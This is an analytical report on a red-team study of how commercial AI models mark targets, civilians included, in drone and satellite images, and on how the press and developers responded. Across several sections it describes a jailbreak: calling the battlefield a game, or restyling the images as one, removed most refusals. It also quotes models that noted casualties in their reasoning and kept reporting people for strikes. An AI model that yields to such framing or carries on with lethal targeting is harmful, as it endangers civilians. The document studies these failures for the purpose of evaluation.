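# Reactions to the Vals AI Drone-Targeting Findings

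## What Vals AI tested and what it found

Vals AI, a San Francisco start-up that evaluates other companies' models, published *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* on 17 November 2026. The study, by Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov, examines how readily commercial AI models help find people and targets in drone and satellite pictures. According to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026), they tested 14 models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Most of the models did what the researchers asked, and they often marked civilians along with soldiers and tanks. Models that declined usually complied once the researchers told them that the battlefield was part of a game.

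Researchers who test AI models for misuse have mostly worried about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and developers have put guardrails around those subjects. Conventional weapons have had much less attention, though Vals AI had a few earlier results to cite. Anthropic had recently found that models can help to develop such weapons, including guidance software for simulated attack drones, and the testing company Andon Labs had shown that models are getting better at writing software that makes a drone follow a target. Those tests measured skill, while Jaff and Ozerov wanted to find out whether a model would be willing to perform a small part of a weapon's operation if asked.

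The kill chain is the military term for the sequence of finding a target, striking it and assessing the result. Software can be used at different points in that sequence. A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets for people who decide on the strike. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the Pentagon relied on one such program, the Maven Smart System, to identify priority targets in Iran in 2026. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Both kinds of system can use a box drawn around a vehicle in a drone image, and Jaff and Ozerov focused their tests on that early step. They never asked a model to order a strike, a request that models typically refuse.

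A developer's technology can stop a request like this in two ways. The model can refuse, a behavior that comes from its training, or a blocking classifier can step in. The classifier is a separate program that screens requests or answers and stops those it flags as dangerous, regardless of what the model would have done. Vals AI encountered a few refusals but was never stopped by a blocking classifier. The only safeguard the researchers faced was therefore the model's refusals, which a user can try to overcome by persuading it to answer.

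### Targets in drone images

For the drone test, Jaff and Ozerov built a three-dimensional computer scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine. They filled it with trenches, villages, roads, armoured vehicles and soldiers, as well as civilians, journalists, medics and ambulances. They saved frames from almost 200 camera views in the scene to imitate what kamikaze, bomber and observer drones would see. Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ выбирает мирных жителей для ударов. Достаточно назвать войну игрой*, a Russian-language account on the news site SecurityLab, that the researchers then ran the frames through an image model that added terrain detail, video interference and a drone camera's on-screen readouts, so that the result would pass for a real recording.

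Vals AI gave each model a frame and asked it to mark the military targets in it. The target-marking rate is the share of trials in which a model marked at least one target, and most of the percentages that news outlets later repeated are target-marking rates. Wilkins (2026), in *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers*, quotes the main result that every model marked targets at least some of the time, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest rate, at 71%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the lowest, at 6%. Terrill (2026) summarized the results more roughly in the Military Times article *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*, writing that about half of the models identify targets straight away.

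The 71% measures how often Opus 5.5 complied with requests to mark targets, not how often it marked civilians. If a frame contains a tank, two soldiers and an ambulance, a model scores a hit whether it marks only the tank or both the tank and the ambulance. Under the law of armed conflict, the tank and the soldiers are ordinarily lawful targets, while the ambulance is protected, as are medics, civilians, and soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. A model could therefore in principle reach 100% without marking a single protected person. A rate of zero doesn't prove good judgement either, because a model that refuses every request also scores zero. Antipov warns readers against misreading the rate, as does NEWSru.co.il's *ИИ выбирал мирных жителей, скорые и школу в Иране* (2026), a Russian-language report on an Israeli news site.

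The evidence about civilians in the drone test is less precise. According to Vals AI, models "often targeted civilians, ambulances, and surrendering or incapacitated soldiers". Antipov reports that Opus 5.5 sometimes marked several such people or vehicles in one frame. But Jaff and Ozerov state that they did not specifically evaluate targeting accuracy, so "often" is best read as describing the many examples they show, not a measured share. The examples are still useful because the researchers placed every figure in the scene themselves and therefore know whether a particular box landed on a medic.

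A model might also answer more freely if it took the artificial scenes for a simulation from the start. Jaff and Ozerov also used real combat footage, which partly addresses this concern. In the clips that Antipov describes, an FPV drone (one that a pilot steers through its camera) closes in on a soldier before what appears to be a strike. Opus 5.5 kept marking the soldier up to the last frames. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at first refused to locate the soldier, then agreed after the researchers brought up a video game. A few clips are not enough to calculate a reliable percentage, but they make it hard to attribute the whole result to unconvincing graphics.

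### The survey flight

The second test dropped the word "target". A model viewed images from a simulated observer drone over a battlefield and reported whether people were visible. The test ran as one long exchange, so the model could still see all the earlier images and its answers. Each time it reported people, a simulated strike followed, and the model then saw a new picture of the same place with wreckage, bodies and wounded. In one version, the model also chose where the drone would fly next. Nobody told the model to pick anyone for attack. Jaff and Ozerov wanted to know whether it would connect its reports with the deaths that followed, and stop.

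Most models carried on. The report opens with fragments from three of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, received its first picture of casualties and produced reasoning text that mentioned people lying on the ground, followed by the words "Must not overthink safety". It then reported a human below, as before. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash described the same picture in its reasoning as a scene with casualties, added "that's fine, just report", and reported people too. GPT-6 Astra worked through all 30 locations on its map, and a picture of the aftermath followed 20 of its reports. These fragments from Vals AI matter because they rule out the kindest explanation. Neither Kimi nor DeepSeek had missed the bodies. Both had put them into words and then gone back to the task. (Reasoning text is an imperfect guide to why a model does what it does, but it is decent evidence of what the model has picked out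 in an image.)

Opus 5.5 did better here than its record on the drone images would suggest, though it was sometimes slow to refuse. In one sequence that Antipov recounts, it stopped only after eight strikes, by which time the dead and wounded included civilians, children, people in press or aid workers' vests, and a surrendering soldier. Opus 5.5 recognised what was happening and refused to help find more people to attack. In one of the survey scenarios, it refused to continue in about 90% of sequences.

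The 90% figure is the share of sequences in which the model stopped at some point, so a sequence that ends after eight strikes counts as a refusal just like one that ends after the first. For assessing harm, the number of strikes before the refusal matters at least as much as the refusal itself.

The researchers then restyled the pictures to look like a computer game while keeping the details that let a model recognise people and objects. Refusals by Opus 5.5 in that scenario fell from about 90% of sequences to about 20%. In the drone test, the researchers had told models in words that they were in a game, whereas here they conveyed this through the style of the pictures.

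### Satellite images of Minab

The third test used a real place where the error under study had already killed people. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US air and missile campaign against Iran, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school, which stood next to a military complex in the southern city of Minab. According to the Arms Control Association, the New York Times cited US officials as saying that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* lists inquiries by the BBC, NPR, CBC and the New York Times that all concluded that US forces had most likely carried out the strike, and mentions a preliminary finding that blamed outdated intelligence. Whether AI helped choose the target is disputed.

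Reported death tolls range from just over 150 to 175. Vals AI gives more than 150 civilians, most of them children. The Arms Control Association gives over 170, mostly students, and Vision of Humanity gives 175, most of them girls between 7 and 12. The lower figures in some reports count only children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times estimate of 120 children killed, and Wilkins counts 123 schoolchildren among a total of over 150 dead.

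Jaff and Ozerov gave the models satellite images of the area taken in 2024 and 2025, before the strike, and asked them to mark targets and rank them by priority. Antipov notes that a fence had separated the school grounds from the military complex for several years by then, and that the more detailed images showed children on a playground. The images therefore contained evidence that the site was a school, or at least not a barracks.

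In this test the researchers counted how often each model marked the school, a more specific measure than willingness. They ran 32 trials per model in each condition. Opus 5.5 marked the school most often, in 22 ordinary trials (69%) and 23 trials with the game framing (72%). An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, marked it in 6% of trials, which would be two of 32. The three OpenAI models never marked the school in ordinary trials, but all three did with the game framing. EconoTimes gives the rates as 28% for GPT-6 Astra, 34% for GPT-6 Luna and 41% for GPT-6.1 Sol, which works out to nine, 11 and 13 trials.

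Anthropic's older models look much safer than its newer ones, but it is not clear that they were better at recognizing schools. NEWSru.co.il reports that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, marked at least one target of any kind in only 6% of satellite trials, compared with 92% for Opus 5.5. A model that marks almost nothing will hardly ever mark a school. If Opus 4.6 behaved like its predecessor, its good result may come mostly from not taking part. It is an open question what changed between the older models and Opus 5.5. The newer model may be more likely to comply, better at reading satellite images, or both.

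(It is tempting to divide 69 by 92 and conclude that Opus 5.5 marked the school in three quarters of the trials in which it marked anything. That doesn't work. No whole number of trials out of 32 comes to 92%, so the two percentages must come from different sets of trials.)

### How much the game framing changed

The table compares the ordinary and game trials. Wilkins reports the drone figures, and EconoTimes reports the Minab figures.

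| Model | What counted | Ordinary trials | With game framing | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Any target, drone images | 6% | 92% | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Any target, drone images | 36% | 82% | 46 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | The school, Minab | 0% | 41% | 41 |
| GPT-6 Luna | The school, Minab | 0% | 34% | 34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | The school, Minab | 0% | 28% | 28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | The school, Minab | 69% | 72% | 3 |

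Within each test, the framing added more to the models that started low than to the one that started higher. On the drone images, GPT-6 Astra gained 86 points from 6%, and Sonnet 5.5 gained 46 from 36%. On the school, the three OpenAI models gained between 28 and 41 points from zero, and Opus 5.5 gained 3 from 69%. Models that started higher had less room to gain, but that can't explain the whole difference. GPT-6 Astra gained about nine tenths of the points available to it (86 of 94), Sonnet 5.5 a little over seven tenths (46 of 64), and Opus 5.5 about one tenth (3 of 31). Opus 5.5's gain came from a single trial, 23 against 22, which is well within what chance would produce.

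The game framing most likely removes refusals and does little else. GPT-6 Astra had refused in most of its ordinary drone trials, even though there were things to mark: with the game framing, it marked something in 92% of trials. Removing the refusals would therefore raise its rate sharply. Opus 5.5 rarely refused in the Minab test. In the ten ordinary trials in which it didn't mark the school, it probably wasn't objecting to the task. It may just have marked other buildings, and the game framing gives a model no particular reason to mark different ones.

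The same reasoning suggests that OpenAI's zeros out of 32 came from refusals, which hid what the models would do once they took part. (Zero out of 32 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%.) If the models had been able to tell a school from a military compound and had acted on the difference, they should have left the school unmarked, or nearly so, when given a game story. Instead they marked it in between nine and thirteen of 32 trials. This is an inference from totals, and a model might also be less careful about schools when it believes that nobody can get hurt, though the danger to people under a real drone would be the same in either case.

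The game framing also complicates the ranking of developers that spread with the news. *研究：Anthropic等先进AI模型频繁将平民误判为军事目标* (2026), a brief that the Chinese financial news service 格隆汇 ran on the day of publication, reported that Anthropic's models performed worst and OpenAI's relatively better. *Модели ИИ определяют гражданских лиц в качестве целей для ударов* (2026), from the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал, also put Anthropic last. That ranking is fair for the ordinary trials. Under the game framing, GPT-6 Astra marks targets in 92% of the drone trials and Sonnet 5.5 in 82%, though Opus 5.5 still marks the school far more often than any OpenAI model. OpenAI's advantage came largely from refusals, which gave way when the models were told the scenario was a game, a claim any user can make.

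Wilkins and EconoTimes give percentages only for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Vals AI's general findings, which also cover models from Google, Meta and the Chinese companies, are that every model marked targets some of the time, no classifier blocked any request, and all the frontier models (the most capable ones available) lacked sufficient safeguards. These findings show that the weakness is not limited to two American companies, but they don't show whether Gemini or DeepSeek does better or worse than Claude.

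### What the tests did not measure

Vals AI states that Jaff and Ozerov did not establish how effective the models would be inside a deployed weapon. They also did not specifically evaluate how accurately the models locate a target, whether their choices would comply with the law of armed conflict, or how they would perform in actual US military procedures. No model had to decide on a strike, so the results do not show that any of them would. As 24 Канал points out, the tests also used the versions that the companies sell to ordinary customers, not those they supply to armed forces.

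If a model's boxes are inaccurate, a professional army has a reason not to use it, but a group that cares little about whom it hits may not mind. Vals AI identifies non-state actors of this sort as the main worry.

General-purpose models normally run in data centres, and a drone in its final approach can't wait for an answer over a poor connection or carry the computers needed to run such a model on board. EconoTimes reports that Vals AI itself considered live targeting with these models impractical for now. Jaff and Ozerov were more concerned about slower work behind the lines. Somebody with a large archive of battlefield video could have a commercial model label it, then use the labels to train a small, fast targeting program that fits on a drone. Delay hardly matters for that job, and errors matter less than in flight because a person can check a sample of the labels and throw out the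 bad ones. The drone test resembles this use most closely, since it gave models still frames and asked them to mark what was in them. Someone building such a targeting program mainly needs a model that will agree to do the labelling, and the tests measured whether models would agree.

Jaff and Ozerov call for new safeguards and for alignment training (training that shapes how a model behaves) directed at this kind of misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI have told reporters that they are working on additional measures. The study also makes the broader claim that models which go along with lethal tasks may bring "catastrophic misalignment risks involving autonomous weapons", meaning roughly that an AI system might one day use such weapons for ends that no person chose. The tests offer little direct support for this claim, because in every test the models were carrying out or declining a person's request.

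## How the press in Ukraine, Britain, India and elsewhere reported the findings

Journalists began reporting the study within hours, and most of the coverage appeared within two days. Nearly all of it draws on the Vals report and an article published the same day by TechCrunch, an American technology news site. No outlet appears to have repeated any of the tests. What readers in Kyiv, London or Hyderabad learned therefore depended on which text a journalist had used and what the journalist left out.

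### How the story travelled

TechCrunch's headline was about tricking AI models into identifying civilians as military targets by telling them it's a game. Judging by the outlets that drew on its article, TechCrunch also described the Minab school result, mentioned Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, said that Anthropic's models had done worst, and included comments from Anthropic and OpenAI.

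The story reached Ukrainian readers almost at once, when UA.NEWS published *Vals finds AI can label civilians as targets* (2026) at 19:27 Kyiv time on 17 November (9:27 a.m. in San Francisco). 格隆汇 published a brief in Chinese the same day. On the morning of 18 November, the Telugu-language newspaper Andhra Jyothy published *పౌరులు, పాఠశాలలపై టార్గెట్* (2026) in India, followed by Antipov in Russia and NEWSru.co.il in Israel. IBTimes UK published its report shortly before noon in London, 24 Канал in the afternoon and EconoTimes in the evening.

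The Ukrainian technology site Internetua and Wilkins, of the American site Futurism, followed on 19 November. Terrill's article for Military Times came last, on 25 November. It also ran on Air Force Times and went out to sister titles covering the US Army, Navy and Marine Corps.

Some of these journalists worked from TechCrunch and some from the Vals report itself. UA.NEWS credits TechCrunch in its headline, and 24 Канал does so near the top of its article. Antipov and NEWSru.co.il link to the Vals report instead and give more of the numbers. EconoTimes used both, taking trial counts from Vals AI's charts and the companies' comments from TechCrunch. Wilkins quotes the Vals report at length and credits TechCrunch with spotting it first.

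### Ukraine

The Ukrainian press had more reason than most to look closely at the study, since Jaff and Ozerov based both drone tests on the war in Ukraine. UA.NEWS nevertheless filed its article under "Around the World", although the site has sections for the war with Russia and for technology. The article starts well, reporting that the researchers could get the companies' models to label potential targets, including civilians, schools and soldiers who appeared to be surrendering. It also explains that some of the pictures were artificial and others real, and that nobody asked the models to decide on strikes, a point that some longer articles left out. UA.NEWS published the article in Ukrainian, English, Polish, Russian and Chinese.

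24 Канал published the fullest Ukrainian account. Its headline warns that this is open to anyone, and its first sentence explains that everybody can use these models on the internet. The article describes the drone and satellite tests, gives the school result for Claude Opus 5.5 and quotes spokesmen for Anthropic and OpenAI. It also reports several of the study's limits, but omits the one most relevant to its headline, that Vals AI did not specifically evaluate how accurately the models pick targets.

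24 Канал also published the article in Russian, but that version gets one detail wrong. In the Ukrainian text, the model labels battlefield footage, the use that worried Vals AI more than live targeting. In the Russian text, it splits the footage into segments, which is harmless video editing and would not train a targeting program to recognise soldiers. Both versions later mention training data, so a careful reader could still work out the danger.

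Internetua's *ШІ моделі можна обманом змусити ідентифікувати цивільних осіб як військові цілі* (2026) is much shorter. It omits percentages, comments from the companies and the study's limits. It gives Vals AI as its source and doesn't mention TechCrunch, but it is very likely a translation of the first part of TechCrunch's article. The Ukrainian headline matches TechCrunch's almost word for word, the photograph loads from TechCrunch's server, and the paragraph on Anthropic and the Pentagon links to three earlier TechCrunch stories.

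That paragraph also contains an error that looks like the result of machine translation. Anthropic told the Defense Department not to use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous warfare, but read literally, Internetua's sentence means that the department set these restrictions. The sentence first treats "Anthropic" as feminine, then uses a neuter pronoun for it, and the nearest neuter noun is "ministry," meaning the Defense Department.

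None of the three Ukrainian outlets appears to have asked a Ukrainian soldier, drone maker or official about the findings. 24 Канал quotes only the two company spokesmen on the study, and Internetua quotes nobody. This is the largest gap in the Ukrainian coverage, because people who fly or build drones could have helped answer questions that Vals AI left open. A drone pilot could have said whether the artificial frames look like footage from a real camera. A manufacturer might have known whether anyone already uses commercial models to label combat video, or whether the labels would be good enough to be useful.

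### Britain and India

In Britain, only the business news site IBTimes UK seems to have covered the study. The BBC, the Guardian, the Independent, the Telegraph and the Daily Mail do not appear to have reported it, although a passing mention in a longer article would be easy to miss. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) focuses on only one company and one place. The full headline includes the 69% figure and says the test came months after a deadly US strike. Unlike TechCrunch and the Ukrainian outlets, which led with the trick, IBTimes UK led with the result obtained without it.

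The 69% in the headline is correct and is the rate for marking the school, so the headline is more exact than those that combine civilians with a percentage for targets of any kind. But it says "Claude", although the figure is for Opus 5.5 alone. The older Opus 4.6 hardly ever marked the school. IBTimes UK's summary for search engines and social media gives the result as "69–72% of simulated trials", which reads like a margin of error around a single measurement. The two numbers come from separate conditions, one without the game framing and one with it.

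Two smaller phrases in the same article could also mislead. Its subheading says the tests raise concerns about "the reliability of military AI systems", but the researchers didn't test any military system, and it is hard to tell whether their results carry over to one. A photo caption refers to "video-game-style simulations", although the model was looking at real satellite pictures of Minab. EconoTimes describes this condition better, writing that the researchers presented the task as a game.

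India had even less coverage. The Telugu newspaper Andhra Jyothy, a regional paper serving mainly Andhra Pradesh and Telangana, reported the findings, but no national English-language newspaper or broadcaster and no Hindi outlet seems to have done so. India has news in so many languages that there may well have been other regional reports. Andhra Jyothy's headline names civilians and schools as the targets and mentions concern about how AI models behave. The article opens by calling the findings startling and reports that some models identified ordinary civilians, schools and ambulances as military targets. Its keywords include Vals AI, the Minab school and Claude Opus 5.5, but none connects the story to India.

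Andhra Jyothy, UA.NEWS, 24 Канал and Internetua all write "schools", but the satellite test involved only one school, which was next to a military complex. The models' answers about it cannot show how often they would mark a school in an ordinary town.

### Israel, Russia and the United States

The Israeli site NEWSru.co.il published the most careful of the short accounts. It describes the drone pictures as imitations of drone footage and the satellite pictures as real, and it distinguishes between telling a model that it is in a game and restyling the images to look like a game. It also reports that many models went on finding targets after being shown the dead. Its opening statement that existing safety mechanisms do not always prevent the choice of civilian targets is, if anything, too mild, since Vals AI never encountered a blocking classifier and found refusals uncommon.

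Antipov gave Russian readers a more detailed account of the tests than any of the other articles, including the number of trials behind the school percentages. The line under his headline calls AI "for combat drones" (in Russian) dangerously obedient, but the models were general-purpose commercial ones that weren't built for drones. He lists the trenches, roads, armoured vehicles, soldiers and civilians on the virtual battlefield but doesn't mention that the researchers had placed it in eastern Ukraine, which is a notable omission for a Russian audience, whatever the reason.

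Among the English-language articles, the one from EconoTimes, a business site, best explains what the tests could not establish. It also says that the companies made their comments to TechCrunch, whereas 24 Канал quotes the spokesmen without saying whom they were speaking to.

EconoTimes does not report that the United States bombed the school. The article mentions "pre-strike satellite imagery" but doesn't explain the strike, so the school seems like an arbitrary example. The illustration makes this worse, because its caption says in the present tense that a school "stands beside a secured military complex in Minab", nine months after the attack destroyed it. The picture is credited to EconoTimes.ai, which suggests that it is computer-generated, though its caption is worded like a news photograph's.

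Wilkins's article is the angriest. He describes the game framing as a way to unlock a "warcrime mode" and connects the study with earlier reports of AI in attacks on civilians. He is also the only one of these writers to give several figures from the drone test for more than one company. His article doesn't include a reply from any developer or mention the study's limits.

The table compares four of the articles.

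| Article | Percentages | Developers' replies | Limits of the study | Outlet's own addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Канал, 18 November | The school, for Opus 5.5 only | Anthropic and OpenAI | No strike decisions; live guidance difficult; commercial versions only | None apparent |
| EconoTimes, 18 November | The school, for Opus 5.5 and three OpenAI models | Anthropic and OpenAI | No strike decisions; accuracy and legality not measured; live targeting impractical | A sentence on the defence company Helsing |
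| Wilkins, 19 November | Any target in drone images, for four models | None | None | Background on earlier attacks |
| Internetua, 19 November | None | None | None | None |

The last column is almost empty. According to the sentence on Helsing, which links to an earlier EconoTimes story, the company has described its Clarity battlefield platform as including human review of targets. Wilkins's background information comes from published articles and Amnesty International's March statement on the Minab strike. None of the four articles quotes an independent specialist, such as an expert in the law of armed conflict or an engineer who builds targeting software, on whether the tests were any good.

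### The game framing in the headlines

Most outlets led with the deception, which is the study's most surprising result and the easiest to explain in one line. Antipov wrote in his headline that it is enough to call the war a game. 24 Канал claimed in the caption of its main picture that a single phrase made AI from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google look for targets among schools and civilians. Terrill used the milder phrase "easily coaxed".

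In most cases, Jaff and Ozerov write, they got targeting information directly, without any refusal. The game framing mattered for the minority of requests that met resistance. This is worse than what people who see only the headline will probably assume, which is that the models refuse such work until somebody lies to them. Someone relying on the headlines to fix the problem might train the models to recognize game stories, which would not fix the models that marked targets without one.

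24 Канал's headline is hard to believe from the article alone, because the only percentages it gives are 69% and 72% for Opus 5.5, a difference of three points. IBTimes UK uses the same two figures, but its headline doesn't depend on the trick. The figures for GPT-6 Astra on drone images, which Antipov and Wilkins both report, do show that the trick works, as do those for the OpenAI models on the school, which EconoTimes and NEWSru.co.il include.

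Wilkins's headline has a similar problem. It says that you can trick Claude into drone striking civilians by telling it everything is a video game. Among the Claude models in his article, Sonnet 5.5's behaviour changed most, while Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 reached their high rate without being tricked. All of these figures are rates of marking targets, and Wilkins writes "at least one target" each time, but under that headline many readers will take them as rates for civilians.

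### Real scenes and real strikes

Vals AI states that most of its drone scenes use generated images, but Wilkins wrote that the researchers gave the models "aerial drone footage of various real-world scenes". The mistake is understandable, because the researchers did include some genuine combat video and the satellite pictures were real. However, the percentages Wilkins quotes come from the drone-image test, so describing its scenes as real hides an obvious reason to doubt the result.

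The headline goes further, adding "in Real Life" after its mention of drone strikes. No model in the study controlled a drone, and none had to order an attack. The survey flight could justify part of the wording, because a model that kept reporting people was in some sense helping with strikes. But Wilkins doesn't describe that test, and its strikes were also simulated. The article's first description, that users can dupe models into "identifying targets for military strikes", is accurate and would have been alarming enough for a headline.

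Wilkins's wider conclusion has the same weakness. He writes that belligerents who want to use the technology for deadly strikes "would have no problem doing so". Vals AI showed that the models' refusals would be little obstacle, but it did not show that the models would work well in a weapon, so an army could still run into plenty of problems.

The coverage also varies in how firmly it ties AI to the attack on the Minab school. Wilkins states as fact that the United States used AI as part of the decision to launch the strike. 24 Канал attributes to Bloomberg the claim that excessive reliance on AI contributed to the attack. Vals AI is more cautious, noting only that Claude has "reportedly been used for targeting" in the war on Iran. The test cannot settle whether AI played a part. Opus 5.5 marked the school in a trial in the autumn of 2026, which shows that a model can make this error but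 not what information the people who planned the February strike had.

### "About half" of the models

Terrill wrote that about half of the commercial models identify targets immediately, and that almost all do so when told it is for a game. The first claim seems at first to contradict the Vals report, in which refusals were uncommon.

Both statements can be true, because Vals AI was referring to requests across all the tests when it said "most cases", while Terrill was counting models. For example, if seven of the 14 models nearly always complied and the other seven complied in a third of their trials, about half of the models would identify targets readily, but about two thirds of all requests would succeed.

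The trouble with "about half" is the line that it draws between models that comply and models that don't. The reported rates for ordinary drone trials range from 6% to 71%, so even the most willing models marked nothing in some trials. Where somebody puts the dividing line decides how many models fall on the bad side of it. For a person who means harm the line hardly matters, because a request that fails can be sent again. Sonnet 5.5, which complied 36% of the time, would comply at least once in five independent attempts with a probability of 1 − 0.64⁵, or about 89%. (Attempts on the same picture are probably not fully independent, so the true figure may be lower.)

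Terrill's headline is among the most accurate in English. It says that the models identify "military targets" and does not mention civilians, which matches what the target-marking rate measures.

### Did Anthropic's models do worst?

Internetua and 24 Канал both say that Anthropic's models performed worst, and add that no developer did well. The near-identical wording suggests that the claim came from TechCrunch. Internetua calls the result ironic. Anthropic had quarrelled with the Pentagon over its refusal to permit autonomous warfare, yet its models marked targets most readily, and this contrast explains some of the result's appeal to journalists. Antipov makes a narrower claim, about Opus 5.5 and mainly about the school, and supports it with the trial counts. EconoTimes reports the school figures without ranking anyone.

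The claim is fair for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 in the ordinary drone trials, and for Opus 5.5 on the school. It doesn't fit Anthropic's models as a whole, because Sonnet 5.5 had a much lower rate on ordinary drone images, as did Opus 4.6 on the school.

The survey flight gives the clearest reason to distrust the ranking. In one of its scenarios, most models carried on after seeing casualties, but Opus 5.5 usually stopped in the end, at least until the researchers made the pictures look like a game. Internetua applies the word "worst" to the simulated scenarios in general and doesn't mention that test.

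A journalist could have written accurately, in a sentence almost as short, that Anthropic's newest large models marked targets most readily when asked plainly.

### What Anthropic did and did not concede

24 Канал ranks Anthropic last and adds that the company has already admitted that such results are unacceptable. The statement it prints a few lines later, from Anthropic's spokesman Eduardo Maya Silva, contains no such admission. Maya Silva said that the examples in the report clearly break the company's rules, and that Anthropic has blocked users who behave this way and will continue to do so.

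24 Канал reported that Anthropic had called the results unacceptable, but the spokesman's words do not support this. The Russian version repeats the mistake. The statement is about what users do. A customer who asks Claude to mark people for attack is breaking Anthropic's usage policy, and Anthropic may ban that customer. Calling the results unacceptable would be a judgement on Claude, whose training let it answer. Anthropic's work on further safeguards, which was already under way, could be read as a partial concession, since a company satisfied with its models would hardly need more.

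### Findings that most readers never saw

One of the five key points at the top of the Vals report is that most models did not stop after seeing the consequences. It is arguably the most disturbing of the five, but few of the articles include it. Antipov and NEWSru.co.il both report that many models continued. 24 Канал explains that the models saw the results of the simulated strikes but doesn't say what they did next. EconoTimes lists the survey among the three exercises but gives no result for it. Wilkins and Internetua leave it out.

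Vals AI was particularly concerned about non-state actors, but none of the four articles in the table mentions armed groups outside a state's control. 24 Канал comes closest by warning that anyone can use these models. Wilkins writes about "human military officers", who are least likely to need a trick that works on the public version of a chatbot, because an armed force can negotiate its own terms with a supplier.

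All four also omit the study's warning about catastrophic misalignment, and two of them separate the findings from that kind of risk. Internetua places the findings among immediate risks that go beyond the existential threats associated with artificial general intelligence. Wilkins opens by setting aside the question of whether AI might one day wipe out humanity and turns to what people can do with it now. Jaff and Ozerov had argued that the immediate and existential risks are connected. Their tests do little to support this argument, so an editor had good reason to cut it from a short article, but readers of Internetua or Futurism would not guess that the researchers had made it.

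## How OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers responded

Vals AI tested models from eight developers, and the press coverage includes replies from two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI. Spokesmen for both companies commented to TechCrunch, and other outlets repeated their comments. 24 Канал gives the fullest version, in Ukrainian and Russian, and EconoTimes paraphrases them in English. Neither company disputed the results. Both talked mainly about catching customers who misuse their models, although Jaff and Ozerov had complained about how the models themselves behave and how little there is to stop them.

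### Anthropic's reply and its rules on weapons

Anthropic spokesman Eduardo Maya Silva said that the examples break the company's rules and that it blocks users it catches. (24 Канал prints his name in Cyrillic, so the spelling could also be Maia Silva.) He also said that Anthropic has long considered today's most advanced systems too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. Its teams had been working on further safeguards before the Vals report came out, he added, and these would take effect soon.

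He is right about the rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November, five days before Vals AI published its findings. A customer who did for real what the researchers did as a test would violate it in several ways. The section on weapons bars customers from developing or operating software for weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement". That covers the drone images and the satellite images of Minab. The survey flight is less clear because nobody asked for targets, but the section on surveillance forbids tracking people without their consent and gives "battlefield management" as an example. Anthropic also bans jailbreaking, which includes lying to Claude about a game to get past a refusal.

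Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also forbids labelling battlefield video to train a targeting program, a use that worried Vals AI more than live targeting did. The policy bans weapons development, which includes this labelling, and bars customers from training an AI model on Claude's answers without permission. The second rule applies to militias too, although Anthropic seems to have written it with commercial rivals in mind.

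It is less clear whether Jaff and Ozerov themselves broke the rules. They did not operate a weapon, and most of their drone pictures showed people who do not exist. The ban on jailbreaking also exempts anyone with Anthropic's prior authorization, and none of the coverage mentions whether Vals AI had it. Maya Silva's claim is best read as describing what the examples would be if someone sent the same requests from a real battlefield.

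### How new the rules are

Anthropic rewrote its weapons section shortly before the study appeared. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), from a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, preserves part of the section as it stood in April. It barred customers from using Claude for systems designed to cause loss of human life, or to design or develop "weaponization and delivery processes". That wording fits someone building a weapon better than someone who shows a finished model a photograph and asks it to mark the soldiers. The November text covers operating software as well as developing it, and explicitly mentions targeting and drones.

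Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the 8 October post announcing the new text, describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules, with examples drawn from misuse the company had seen over the past year, including in weapons development. Some of the press read the update as an expansion of the rules. IT之家's *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026), a Chinese technology site's summary of a report in The Verge, reports that Anthropic extended its weapons ban to the software and components that make weapons work and to the arming of drones.

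The difference has some bearing on Maya Silva's reply, because part of the testing probably took place under the old text, given that the lead image of the Vals report is in a folder dated 27 October. If Anthropic only clarified its rules in November, the requests were already prohibited, but if it widened them, Silva was probably judging some of the tests by a rule that did not yet apply. Either way, sending such requests today would break the policy.

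Anthropic's previous yearly revision, *Usage Policy update* (2025), dealt with other dangers. It added a section on malicious attacks against computers, networks and infrastructure, prompted by what Claude could now do as an agent, and the changes took effect on 15 September 2025. This fits Vals AI's complaint that conventional weapons have had too little attention.

The October announcement supports Maya Silva's statement that work on safeguards had begun before the Vals report. According to IT之家, Anthropic said it had already found several attempts to use Claude to develop guidance or control software for weapons. This account is third-hand but consistent with Anthropic's own remark about misuse in weapons development. It also makes the test results look worse, because Anthropic knew by early October at the latest that some customers wanted Claude for weapons, yet no classifier intervened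 when Claude Opus 5.5 marked targets.

InternetUA's *Anthropic заборонила ображати Claude* (2026) covered the new policy for Ukrainian readers on 9 October, including the rule against arming drones. Its headline was about another new rule, a ban on abusing Claude.

### Banned but not blocked

Anthropic forbids customers to use Claude for targeting, and Vals found that Claude does it when asked. The rule and the finding are compatible because a usage policy restricts what customers may do but doesn't necessarily stop the model from answering them.

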